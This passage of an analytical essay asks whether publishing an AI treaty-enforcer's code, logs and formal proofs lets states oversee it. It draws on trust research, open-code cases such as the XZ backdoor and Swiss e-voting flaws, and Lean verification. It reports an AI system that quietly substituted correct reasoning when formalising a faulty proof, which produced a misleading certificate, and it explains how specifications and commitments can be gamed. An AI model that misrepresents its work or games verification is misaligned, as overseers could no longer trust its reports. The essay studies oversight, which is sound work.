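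These counts are too low because, as Li and Sun note in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, the EDGAR records miss anyone who gets the information from a company's own website, Yahoo Finance or Bloomberg. The requests are also very unevenly spread. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015) found in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR* that the average user visits the database only a few times a quarter, while a small group uses it almost daily and opens many filings.

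Low readership does not by itself show that a disclosure has failed. Fung and colleagues graded financial reporting as highly effective because managers respond to the investors who do use the reports.

### When a few readers protect the rest

The law professor Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde turned this point into a general argument in 1979. As Bakos and colleagues explain it, a seller who can't tell which buyers read the contract has to offer everyone the same terms. If enough buyers read it and would go elsewhere over a bad term, the seller loses more from their leaving than it gains by imposing the term on everyone else. An informed minority, meaning a small group of capable readers whose reaction disciplines the discloser, then protects people who never open the contract.

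A simplified version shows how large the minority has to be. Let *a* be the share of buyers who read the contract, *m* the seller's profit on each sale with fair terms, and *s* the extra profit per sale from a harsh term. Suppose that every reader refuses the harsh term and nobody else notices it. With fair terms the seller earns *m* per potential buyer. With the harsh term it earns (1 − *a*)(*m* + *s*). Fair terms are more profitable when

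*a* > *s* / (*m* + *s*).

If the seller makes $10 on a sale and the harsh term adds $1, more than 9 percent of buyers must read the terms to deter the seller from using it. In Schwartz and Wilde's numerical example, one-third of consumers are informed, though the example concerns prices and uses different assumptions. The share of software shoppers who read is far below both figures. If 0.2 percent of buyers read, they can deter only a term that adds less than about two cents to the seller's $10.

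In the 2009 version of the licence study, Bakos and colleagues made a similar comparison using an estimate of what it would cost a company to promise maintenance and support. They found that the company would do better to lose every buyer who read the licence than to offer this one term. The result would probably hold even if readers were ten or a hundred times as common.

This does not prove that software licences are unfair, since a company may also worry about its reputation. An earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler found that the terms of 647 licences did not all fall to the legal minimum, so something was restraining at least some sellers, though probably not the readers.

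Besides being numerous enough, the readers must want roughly what everyone else wants, be willing to act on a bad term, and be able to switch to an alternative. Nobody can switch to another enforcer, but a few large states with good technical agencies could threaten the authority's budget instead. If they forced it to correct its code, the correction would protect the small state too.

The argument fails, however, if the authority can tell who its readers are, and it would know which states employ specialists. Its staff might check the evidence twice before cutting power in one of those states and only once elsewhere. Large states might then find nothing wrong in the entries they cared about, while the small state's weather model stayed offline. The same problem arises if the large states want something different, such as lenient treatment for their own data centres. A promise to apply the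 same procedure to every state would help, but someone would still have to compare the log entries for large and small states to see whether the authority kept it.

### Waiting for a complaint

Oversight can also work when nobody reads anything in advance. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued this about the US Congress in a 1984 article, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. They replied to critics who said Congress neglected its supervision of federal agencies that the critics were looking for only one kind, the "police patrol", in which Congress itself examines a sample of an agency's actions for violations. Congress often prefers a "fire alarm", which gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress itself. Legislators then spend less time on conduct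 that nobody objects to, and they get credit from voters when they deal with a complaint.

The Wells Fargo case shows the advantage. Customers did not read the bullet point, but they could see the fees, and one of them went to court, which gave lawyers and a judge a reason to read the long document closely. But the bank collected more than $1.4 billion in overdraft fees between 2005 and 2007, so a challenge can come long after the harm has started.

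A fire alarm needs someone who is harmed, knows it and can show that the agency may be at fault. It also needs a listener with the power to act and a way to separate real alarms from false ones. The small state is more likely than any bank customer to know it has been harmed, because it would notice a data centre going offline. Publication would help it show that the enforcer may be at fault, since the log entry might show which signal the enforcer had misread. The weak point is that the state may have no court to hear its complaint.

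Fire alarms would also catch only mistakes with a victim who will complain, such as wrongly shutting down a weather model. If the enforcer misses a forbidden training run, or the authority quietly goes easy on a powerful member, the people who know about it are the ones who benefit. Somebody would have to go on patrol to find those failures, for instance by inspecting a random sample of the data centres that the enforcer had left alone.

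### Skill and numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows how the number of readers trades off against their skill. Suppose that a log or a piece of code contains a flaw, and that each reader has a probability *p* of finding it. One reader misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *n* readers and their chances are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one reader finds it is therefore

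1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1,000 casual readers each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw, the probability that at least one of them finds it is about 10 percent. For 20 specialists who each have a one in ten chance, it is about 88 percent. It would take roughly 21,000 casual readers to match the specialists.

The licence study makes a chance of one in 10,000 plausible for the general public. If one person in 500 opens a document and one in 20 of those notices the flaw, *p* is 0.0001. Even a flaw that anyone could understand may go unnoticed for a long time. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes how PC Pitstop, a software company, included a clause in its licence offering a reward to people who read it and got in touch. Four months passed before someone claimed the $1,000 prize.

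The formula also shows how accumulation makes specialists less likely to find a flaw. Suppose the log is so long that each of the 20 can read only a random 1 percent of the entries. The chance that a given specialist both reads the faulty entry and spots the flaw falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, and the chance that any of the 20 finds it falls from 88 percent to 2 percent. If the small state complains and tells them which night to look at, all 20 can read the right entry, and the chance returns to 88 percent. Fire alarms and specialists therefore work much better together than separately, at least for mistakes that have a victim.

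All of these figures assume that the specialists miss problems independently of one another. If they share training or a tool that makes them overlook the same thing, additional readers add much less than the formula implies. The authority therefore needs enough specialists, and they need to use different methods.

A flaw that someone finds may still go uncorrected. A developer planning a secret run might find a gap in the code and tell nobody, and the authority might ignore an honest specialist who reports one. Suppose that each specialist who finds the flaw has one chance in ten of persuading the authority to act, independently of the others. Then *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.01 for each specialist, and the probability that the 20 get the flaw corrected is 18 percent. If the authority always acted on reports, the probability would be 88 percent. Reaching that level would take about 210 specialists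 who are equally unlikely to persuade the authority, or a rule that obliges it to investigate what the first 20 report.

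## Does disclosure create trust if the public cannot assess it?

Even if 20 specialists read the enforcer's log and get a flaw corrected, nearly everyone else will have read none of it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks an authority that hopes to win their trust through openness misunderstands what trust is for. She made this argument in her Reith Lectures for the BBC, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), and developed it in later papers and talks.

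### Trust in those who deserve it

O'Neill wants trust to be well placed, so that people trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't. Others often treat more trust as the goal. Her counterexample is the financier Bernie Madoff, who took billions of dollars from people who trusted him and got away with it for almost two decades. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017) write in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* that nobody would suggest more trust would have helped. Mistrust can also be misplaced. Some parents refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles, and so exposed their children to the disease.

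To place trust well, people need evidence that someone is honest, competent and reliable in a particular matter. A patient might trust a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. Similarly, the small state could trust the authority to report truthfully what its enforcer did, but doubt that the enforcer can tell a weather model from a forbidden training run. A poll asking whether people "trust the authority" would not separate trust in the authority's honesty from trust in the enforcer's competence.

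People must also be able to assess the evidence. O'Neill says that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to a particular source, run some checks on it and ask the source questions. She recalls that Socrates refused to write anything down because readers can't question a text when its author is absent. But she thinks strangers can trust each other without meeting face to face, provided they offer information the other side can check.

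Publication guarantees none of this. O'Neill and Bardrick describe transparency as only putting content in the public domain, where people with less time or knowledge often can't find, follow or judge it. They want communication instead. O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?* illustrates the difference with medical consent forms. Doctors have to give patients complicated paperwork that many patients can't understand. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but a short, honest account of the operation might have earned more trust. An authority that posted a formal proof and told the small state that everything was there would be acting much like these doctors.

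O'Neill also thinks publicity can make the published material worse. People who know outsiders will read their words may be less truthful, and head teachers who know their references will become public may write bland ones. An official who has to explain each shutdown in the log would feel the same temptation. Automatic entries leave less room for it, though somebody still decides what the software records.

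A citizen who can't check a formal proof, or can't tell whether its specification matches the treaty, has to trust someone who can, even though O'Neill says that people with guarantees or proofs don't need trust.

Her historical evidence is less persuasive than her argument. She points out that reported trust in British institutions fell while transparency rules multiplied. But she doubts the polls that report the fall, and in 2017 she said trust had changed little. Even a real fall wouldn't show that transparency caused it or failed to help, because trust might have fallen further without the rules.

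She prefers to judge trust by what people do. Most of those who say they distrust the water companies still drink tap water. But when people cannot opt out, she considers their conduct poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. The member states are in that position. If they stay in the treaty after the authority publishes its code, it may be only because leaving would look suspicious.

### Experts who know that outsiders are watching

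Nguyen defends O'Neill's argument about evasion and argues that the problem is worse than O'Neill suggests. Experts know things that non-experts don't, so some of their real reasons will make no sense to the public. Experts can respond by inventing other reasons for the public, which is the deception that worries O'Neill. But some experts are monitored too closely to deceive the public, or don't want to. They may then act only on reasons that outsiders can understand, and the public loses some of the expertise it needed from them.

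Nguyen's main example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities. For years its rating depended mainly on how much of each donation reached the people the charity was meant to help. Donors found this easy to understand, and charities cut spending on staff and infrastructure to score well. Beyond a certain point the cuts made them worse at their work, because they couldn't hire the right specialists. Nguyen admits that he used the rating for years because he knew too little about charities to see what was wrong with it.

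Suppose the enforcer distinguishes forbidden runs from weather models quite well by combining many weak signals, but nobody can explain its decisions in a paragraph. The authority is under pressure to give reasons every member state can follow, so it replaces this method with a limit on electricity use. Anyone can now check a decision, but the decisions are less accurate, because the weather model exceeds the limit and a careful evader stays just below it.

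This is a real drawback, but it may be worth accepting. Nguyen accepts that transparency helps to fight corruption and bias, which thrive, as expertise does, where judgements go unexplained. He recommends it, with care, where the stakes are high and corruption is likely. The stakes are certainly high when an authority can switch off a country's data centres. Unlike the donors in his charity example, who mainly want results, a state that has lost its machines also wants reasons it can contest.

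Another way to avoid the problem is to judge experts by their results. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, describes such an argument by the economist Andrea Prat. An investor can monitor a fund manager by looking at the yearly returns or by asking for an explanation of the strategy. Prat argues that asking for an explanation produces worse returns, because managers do what the investor will find sensible instead of what they think will work. But the enforcer has no equivalent of a yearly return. The authority can count shutdowns but not the forbidden runs it failed to notice, and experts may disagree about whether a given shutdown was right.

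### Seeing a system without knowing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a related argument about algorithms in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, focusing on why it is inadequate for understanding and governing algorithmic systems.

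The small state would struggle both to understand the enforcer and to govern it. Its officials might find the log line where the estimated probability of a breach crossed the threshold for action, and still not know why the enforcer gave a weather model such a high probability. Even if they found out, they would need a forum of the kind Bovens describes to hold the authority to account.

People can also see a great deal and misunderstand it. In 2009, many emails between climate scientists became public just before an international climate summit. In one, a scientist wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline", which looked like fraud to many outsiders. Eight investigations followed, and according to Moore the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud. Most of the controversy came from people who misunderstood how scientists normally work.

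Moore is replying to Stephen John, who concludes from such cases that scientists should sometimes hide complications from the public to lead it to sound beliefs. Moore objects that this works only on people who already trust the scientists and don't know they are hiding things. An authority that left false alarms out of its log to protect a good enforcer's reputation would run the same risk, because one leak would give every member state a reason to doubt the rest of the log.

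### Experiments on trust in government

On average, transparency seems to raise trust in government slightly. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* is a meta-analysis that combines 436 effect sizes from 49 studies. The average effect is positive and statistically significant, at 0.13. That is small whether the number is a correlation, which would mean transparency accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in trust (0.13² ≈ 0.017), or a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

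*Transparency and trust* reports three experiments in which online disclosure did not raise trust in a government organisation. Disclosure could even lower trust when people were disappointed by how open the organisation was.

People may not trust an authority more just because they could look at its records. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two survey experiments in which researchers told samples of American adults about the Freedom of Information Act or open government data. This tended to make no difference to their trust in government agencies, or to lower it slightly.

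The effect of transparency also depends on the audience. In the online experiment reported in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, some participants knew little about the subject and were inclined to distrust government. A high level of transparency made them see the government as more benevolent. It had no such effect on participants who knew just as little but were inclined to trust government.

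O'Neill would not necessarily welcome the first group's response, since people who know little may be trusting a body that doesn't deserve it. The results above measure how much people trust a government, but not whether they are right to. To find out, researchers would have to compare reactions to authorities that deserve trust with reactions to authorities that don't. O'Neill wants a large difference between the share of people who trust a deserving authority and the share who trust an undeserving one, whereas average trust depends on the sum of the two shares.

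Suppose that before publication, 60 percent of people trust an authority whether or not it deserves trust. If the published material helps them judge, trust might rise to 80 percent for authorities that deserve it and fall to 40 percent for those that don't. A study with equal numbers of both kinds would still find average trust of 60 percent, so disclosure would appear to have had no effect. If the material merely impresses people, trust in both kinds might rise to 80 percent. The study would then find a gain in trust, although people had become no better at telling the two kinds apart and more of them trusted authorities that didn't deserve it.

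### Labels on AI-assisted news

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann also studied what happens when people disclose that they used AI, in a 2025 paper titled "The transparency dilemma: How AI disclosure erodes trust". Other researchers use the phrase "transparency dilemma" for similar results in journalism.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested whether the amount of detail in a disclosure affects trust. They recruited 40 people around a research campus, and each read 12 short articles that an AI tool had lightly edited or largely written. The first four articles carried no disclosure. On the other eight, one group saw a single line about the use of AI. The other group saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, said humans had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors. Six people later said they had not noticed or read the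 disclosure in at least one session, although the researchers had told them to read it first, so the analysis covers only the other 34.

| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |

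Trust fell significantly only for lifestyle articles with the detailed disclosure. The overall drop in subscriptions under detailed disclosure narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant for articles that AI had largely written. Everyone read the undisclosed articles first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the differences between those articles and the disclosed ones. This doesn't affect the comparison between the one-line and paragraph-long disclosures, where the longer one also significantly lowered trust in lifestyle articles. The sample was small, and everyone in it had used AI tools before. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) goes further than its data when it describes the result simply as a loss of trust from detailed disclosures.

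Lower trust might have been reasonable, because the news outlet was fictional and readers could not look up its record or confirm that an editor had reviewed anything. The researchers' only edit to the largely AI-written articles was to delete a paragraph where the text ran too long. Readers of the detailed version also checked more sources, which is close to the active inquiry that O'Neill recommends, but in interviews more of them cited curiosity than trust as a reason for checking. About two-thirds of the participants said they preferred the detailed version.

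Prajod and colleagues also describe an experiment by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon in which readers found articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy, even though they rated them accurate and fair. The effect was weaker when the article listed its sources. This fits O'Neill's argument, because a list of sources gives readers something to check.

Disclosing the use of AI in an article, however, differs from opening an enforcer to inspection. Readers learn something from the label that they may not have known and may not like, but it gives them little to examine. The member states already know that an AI system enforces the treaty, and the log would give them evidence of what it did. We therefore can't predict from the news experiments how a government would react to reading the log.

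### Deterrence and deserved distrust

Disclosure might be worth having even if it won no trust, because officials who expect scrutiny may behave better. Chen and Ganapati, in *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?*, combined 56 empirical studies and found that transparency reduces government corruption by a small but significant amount. The effect was much larger for openness about public money and for electronic transparency than for freedom of information laws. Some of the association could run the other way, since honest governments have less to lose by publishing.

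O'Neill accepts much of this. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, she calls transparency an effective antidote to secrecy but says it demands too little for communication. She also distinguishes two purposes of accountability: to give institutions a reason to behave well and to give the public evidence it can use. A system can achieve the first without the second. The American law on toxic releases, for instance, led some companies to promise to cut their releases before the public had any figures to read.

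A fall in trust can also be the correct result. If the log shows that the enforcer shut down a weather model on bad evidence, states that trust it less afterwards are judging it more accurately than before. Moore argues that distrust is useful because it motivates people to scrutinise institutions and build safeguards, which then make good conduct more likely. He finds a similar argument in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's work.

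Distrust can also be reasonable and still mistaken. The same is true of trust, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as well-grounded only if the other party is trustworthy, but sometimes justified even when they are not. Someone who read only the climate scientists' worst emails had some reason to be suspicious, and it took an investigation to show that they were wrong.

Moore's example of productive distrust is the AIDS activists who challenged how researchers ran clinical trials. They objected to particular practices that they thought were holding medical science back, not to the science itself. Moore thinks both sides may have learned from the exchange and the science may have improved. He cares less about whether critics start with an accurate picture than about how experts and critics respond to each other's arguments. In the small state's case, the authority would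 have to answer the state's questions about the log and be willing to change the enforcer if the answers were bad.

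## Who could read an enforcement AI's code and check its proofs?

The small state can't question the authority about its enforcer unless somebody on the state's side can read what the authority publishes. To check the source code, a reviewer has to obtain it, confirm that the enforcer runs that version, understand it, and find its faults.

Publishing the source code lets reviewers obtain it, but confirming that the authority runs that version is harder. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that almost nobody can read, so an authority could publish harmless source code and run a binary made from something else. Reproducible builds guard against this. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same binary. Ordinary builds often differ in trivial ways, for instance because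 the compiler records the time of day, and developers have to remove those differences. A reviewer can then compile the published code and compare a short fingerprint of the result with the fingerprint of the authority's binary.

Any competent programmer can check that the published code produces a particular binary, and others can repeat the check. But the small state would also need evidence that the machine that cut off its data centre was running that binary at the time. An inspector could examine the machine, or a security chip inside it could sign a record of what the machine had loaded. With the chip, the state would have to trust both the chip and its manufacturer.

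There is no fixed procedure for understanding the code and finding its faults. The best guide to who can do it, and who bothers to, is the history of systems whose code was already open.

### Three systems with open code

In 2019 Swiss Post let outsiders examine the source code of its internet voting system. Servers in the system shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server must then produce a shuffle proof, evidence that it output the same votes in a new order. This is a calculation about one shuffle, unlike a formal proof about everything a program could do. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that an authority who knew certain secret numbers could alter votes and still produce a shuffle proof that passed verification.

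The fault was in the system's commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: a server fixes a value without revealing it, and should be unable to change it later. In a simplified version, the commitment to a value *a* is

*C* = *g*ᵃ*h*ʳ,

where *g* and *h* are public numbers and *r* is a random number that hides *a*. The envelope stays sealed only if nobody knows how *g* and *h* are related. Suppose that a server knows a number *x* such that *g* = *h*ˣ. Then *C* = *h*ˣᵃ⁺ʳ, and the server can swap *a* for any other value *a*′ if it also swaps *r* for

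*r*′ = *r* + *x*(*a* − *a*′).

The exponent, and therefore *C*, stays the same, so nobody can tell that the server has changed the value. The Swiss Post software generated its public numbers in a way that could let an authority know relations of this kind. A good programmer could read that part of the code and miss the problem without knowing why cryptographers insist that nobody should know *x*.

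According to *How is the Swiss post e-voting system supposed to work* (2019), three teams independently found the flaw in the Swiss e-voting system. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, then described a second weakness, which would let a cheating server turn valid votes into nonsense and still produce a valid-looking proof that it had decrypted them correctly. The findings also mattered outside Switzerland, because the Australian state of New South Wales used software from the same company, according to iTnews' *Crypto defect found in Swiss e-voting system*.

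The second case is XZ, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. In early 2024 it acquired a backdoor, hidden code that gives an outsider secret access to a computer. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. Alden (2024), in *How the XZ backdoor works*, attributes it to "Jia Tan", a co-maintainer of XZ whose name is probably an alias. Anyone could read XZ's code, but for years a single volunteer had maintained it in his own time (LWN, *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*).

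Andres Freund, the database developer who found the backdoor, was running small speed tests rather than reviewing XZ, so a login delay that other people would have ignored mattered to him. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explains that logins on some of his machines were using a lot of processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. The infected versions had already reached some test distributions of Linux, though LWN's account suggests that he found the backdoor before anyone could use it.

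Open code helped Freund trace the slow logins to their cause, but it hadn't led anyone else to the backdoor. Part of the backdoor was missing from the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look, and was only in the release files that Linux distributors download and compile. A reproducible build would not have exposed it, since everyone who compiled the infected release files would have got the same infected binary. To find it, someone would have had to compare the release files with the repository. Freund also had the advantage of running XZ on his own computers every day, whereas outsiders could at best run a copy of the enforcer on invented data.

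Brazil, the third case, opens the code of its electronic voting machines to selected institutions before each election. According to Rádio Cultura Foz (2022), dozens of bodies may inspect it, including political parties, universities, the Federal Police, the armed forces and the bar association. The electoral court (TSE) used to open the code six months before the vote, but opened it a year ahead for the 2022 election, partly in response to President Jair Bolsonaro's attacks on the machines. Jornal do Tocantins reported that the parties and the public prosecutors ignored the early inspection. A Federal Police team began its inspection in August 2022, about six weeks before the vote, when members of the armed forces were also inspecting the code.

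Some of those who come to inspect the code don't stay long. Rápido no Ar reported that before the 2024 local elections, the code was available at all times in a glass room in the basement of the court's headquarters. The Brazilian Computer Society, which must be among the best-qualified bodies on the list, planned to send one representative for two days, from noon to seven, according to AMPB's *Eleições 2024*. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer could read 2,800 lines in those 14 hours, which would be a small part of any national voting system.

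Brazil also holds a public security test, in which any adult citizen can read the code if the court approves their application. For the 2025 test, the TSE calendar allowed two weeks for reading the code. The attack plans in TSE's *lista final de participantes* include loading malicious data into a machine and overflowing the memory of the voting software. A court official told Itabira Online that party representatives had followed six of these tests without pointing out any problem that could affect an election result. But testers have found faults. In 2012 a team led by the computer scientist Diego Aranha read the code and saw that the machine shuffled its stored votes in a predictable way. They put the votes from a simulated election back in the order they were cast, which would threaten the secrecy of the ballot, though not the count.

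In all three cases, the number of people allowed to read the code is a poor guide to how many did. A handful of specialists found the Swiss and Brazilian faults, as the arithmetic of independent readers would predict. They worked in election security, where a researcher can publish a flaw found in a national voting system. Brazil's parties have much more at stake in an election, but perhaps they stayed away because they can attack or defend the machines in public without reading the code.

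The enforcer would interest the same kind of researcher, at least when it was new. XZ, by contrast, was old and dull, and its backdoor arrived in an update. An authority that wanted people to read its tenth update as carefully as the first release would probably have to pay them. (AI systems could do some of the reading, but somebody would have to judge their reports.) Switzerland did this after 2019, when its government commissioned outside reviews from experts, including some of the original critics. Three years after the first flaw came out, Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022) wrote in *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System* that the documents and code kept improving, but that review was still adding to the list of open questions. This was partly a good sign, because clearer documents had exposed existing problems.

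An enforcement AI would presumably rely on a learned model, which limits what even an excellent reviewer could learn from its code. Programmers write the code that trains and runs a neural network, but the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer sets during training. If the enforcer mistook a weather model for a forbidden run, reading the code wouldn't reveal why. The code around the model is still worth reading, because it controls what data the model receives and what happens after the model gives its estimate.

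### What a proof checker does

A formal proof could spare readers much of this work. One widely used tool is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reviewer can check a proof by downloading the files and running a command, without needing to understand the argument.

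She does need to check that nothing is missing. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of an unfinished step, and add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports these checks for ten results that OpenAI published. The main files contained no "sorry" and no new axioms, and relied only on three standard ones. Anyone can repeat the checks and run the proofs through a second, independent kernel in case the first has a fault.

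The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what its title claims, and this is the difficult part. As noze points out, a mistake here produces no error, because the result is still a true theorem, though about the wrong thing.

Suppose a program should sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that throws the list away and returns an empty one meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A proof that the program meets the specification would be correct, and the checker would accept it. The specification needs a second condition, that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Most people would see the gap once somebody explained it in words, but spotting it unaided in the notation takes training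 and a suspicious mind.

Real specifications are much longer. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. Such a kernel, unrelated to Lean's, controls which programs can use memory and devices. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification describes. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years.

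A proof checker verifies the 200,000 lines, so nobody has to read them to know that they are correct. A reviewer can concentrate on the specification, about 4,900 lines, and on what the proof assumes. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of low-level assembly code, the code that starts the machine, and the handling of the processor's caches all work correctly. A fault in any of these could make the kernel misbehave even though the proof is correct. Their list of assumptions is a good model for the enforcer, because without one a reviewer would have to guess what could still go wrong.

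They also accept the cynical view that such a proof only shows that the program has the same mistakes as its specification, but reply that the specification is more abstract than the code and that the proof rules out whole classes of error. The reply is persuasive for seL4, where proving the C code correct exposed 144 defects in it. But seL4 is small, and its designers planned for verification. Its specification also deals with events inside a computer, such as which program may use which piece of memory, whereas the enforcer's mandate concerns what happens in other people's data centres.

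### 722 manuscripts

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), thirty years before seL4, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification would fail because no one would read the proofs. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it, and use the result in their own work, where a mistake is likely to cause trouble. They thought proofs about programs were too long and tedious for any community to do this. They imagined a programmer who receives a 20,000-line proof from a machine along with the word "VERIFIED", and asked why that should convince anyone.

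The seL4 proof is good evidence that they were too pessimistic, since a checker can replace the part of the social process that catches bad steps. It was hard to test whether a checker can replace the rest until OpenAI produced far more proofs than people could read. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced by an unreleased AI model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Mathematicians are probably the world's best readers of proofs, and they had worked on many of these problems for years.

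OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse, invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. It isn't clear who found the problems. Infobae writes that experts detected the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. If OpenAI is right, the speed of the corrections is not evidence of how fast outsiders can read the manuscripts.

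Other evidence suggests that they read slowly. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, tells the story of Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. An OpenAI model that was already available had proved a conjecture in late September, and Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding the proof and rewriting it as fast as they could. Then OpenAI published a proof of the same conjecture in its batch. If each of the 372 problems took two people ten days, the total would be

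372 × 20 = 7,440 working days,

or about 32 years for one person. This is only a rough guide, because it rests on one hurried case in which the two also wrote a paper, and some of the results must be far harder than others. By OpenAI's account, the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

The work doesn't divide evenly either. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* cites one engineer's count of the references in the manuscripts. The most-cited mathematician, Osamu Fujino of Kyoto University, appears in 37 of them. At ten days each, reading those papers would take him more than a year and a half. Some readers gave up much sooner. Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* reprints an essay in which a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems in the collection, but thought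 the paper so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Readers can also refuse to check the proofs. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called the release a show of power. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings. By late November, nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the remaining 719 manuscripts outside mathematicians had read in full. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of them to be correct or repairable, but he worried about the more than half that lack a Lean proof.

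### When the explanation and the proof don't match

The manuscripts with Lean proofs still need readers because a Lean proof may not match the written one, a problem that also matters for an enforcement AI. A month before the large release, OpenAI published a written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time, along with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they didn't correspond.

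They first show how such a mismatch can arise in a simple example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The polynomial *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, because neither factor can be negative in this range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof of this, which factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked to turn the argument into Lean. Astra used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the faulty argument and the Lean certificate would conclude that the argument was sound. An AI system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it can repair or replace the original reasoning along the way.

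One of the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an estimate that limits the size of a certain function and its derivatives. The written version needs control over four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Bastounis and his colleagues say the Lean certificate is no evidence that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

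A mismatch between two arguments matters less for an enforcer than it does for mathematicians, who want to learn the ideas. The small state needs a proof that the enforcer stays within its mandate, but it doesn't care how the proof works. It should worry about a mismatch between two statements, the formal specification and the plain-language summary that the authority would presumably publish. Nearly everyone would read the summary instead of the specification. If the summary were even slightly stronger than the formal statement, as the paper's estimate is stronger than the Lean one, governments would be relying on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

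A dispute over another OpenAI result shows how much a title can differ from its theorem. In October the company announced a 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists kept it private for about a month while they examined it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, describes the committee's assessments of the main result as mostly checking that the Lean statements match the claims in words. That is the right job for experts, since the kernel can't do it. But the post also objects to OpenAI's description of a further result as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, because the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. If the objection is right, checking the proof would not reveal the problem, and someone who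 knew only Lean would miss it too.

### "Never acts outside its mandate"

Suppose that the treaty allows the authority to shut down a data centre only while a prohibited training run is under way there. The authority wants to prove that its enforcer never acts outside this mandate. A first attempt at a specification might be, for every site *s* and time *t*:

Shutdown(*s*, *t*) → Prohibited(*s*, *t*).

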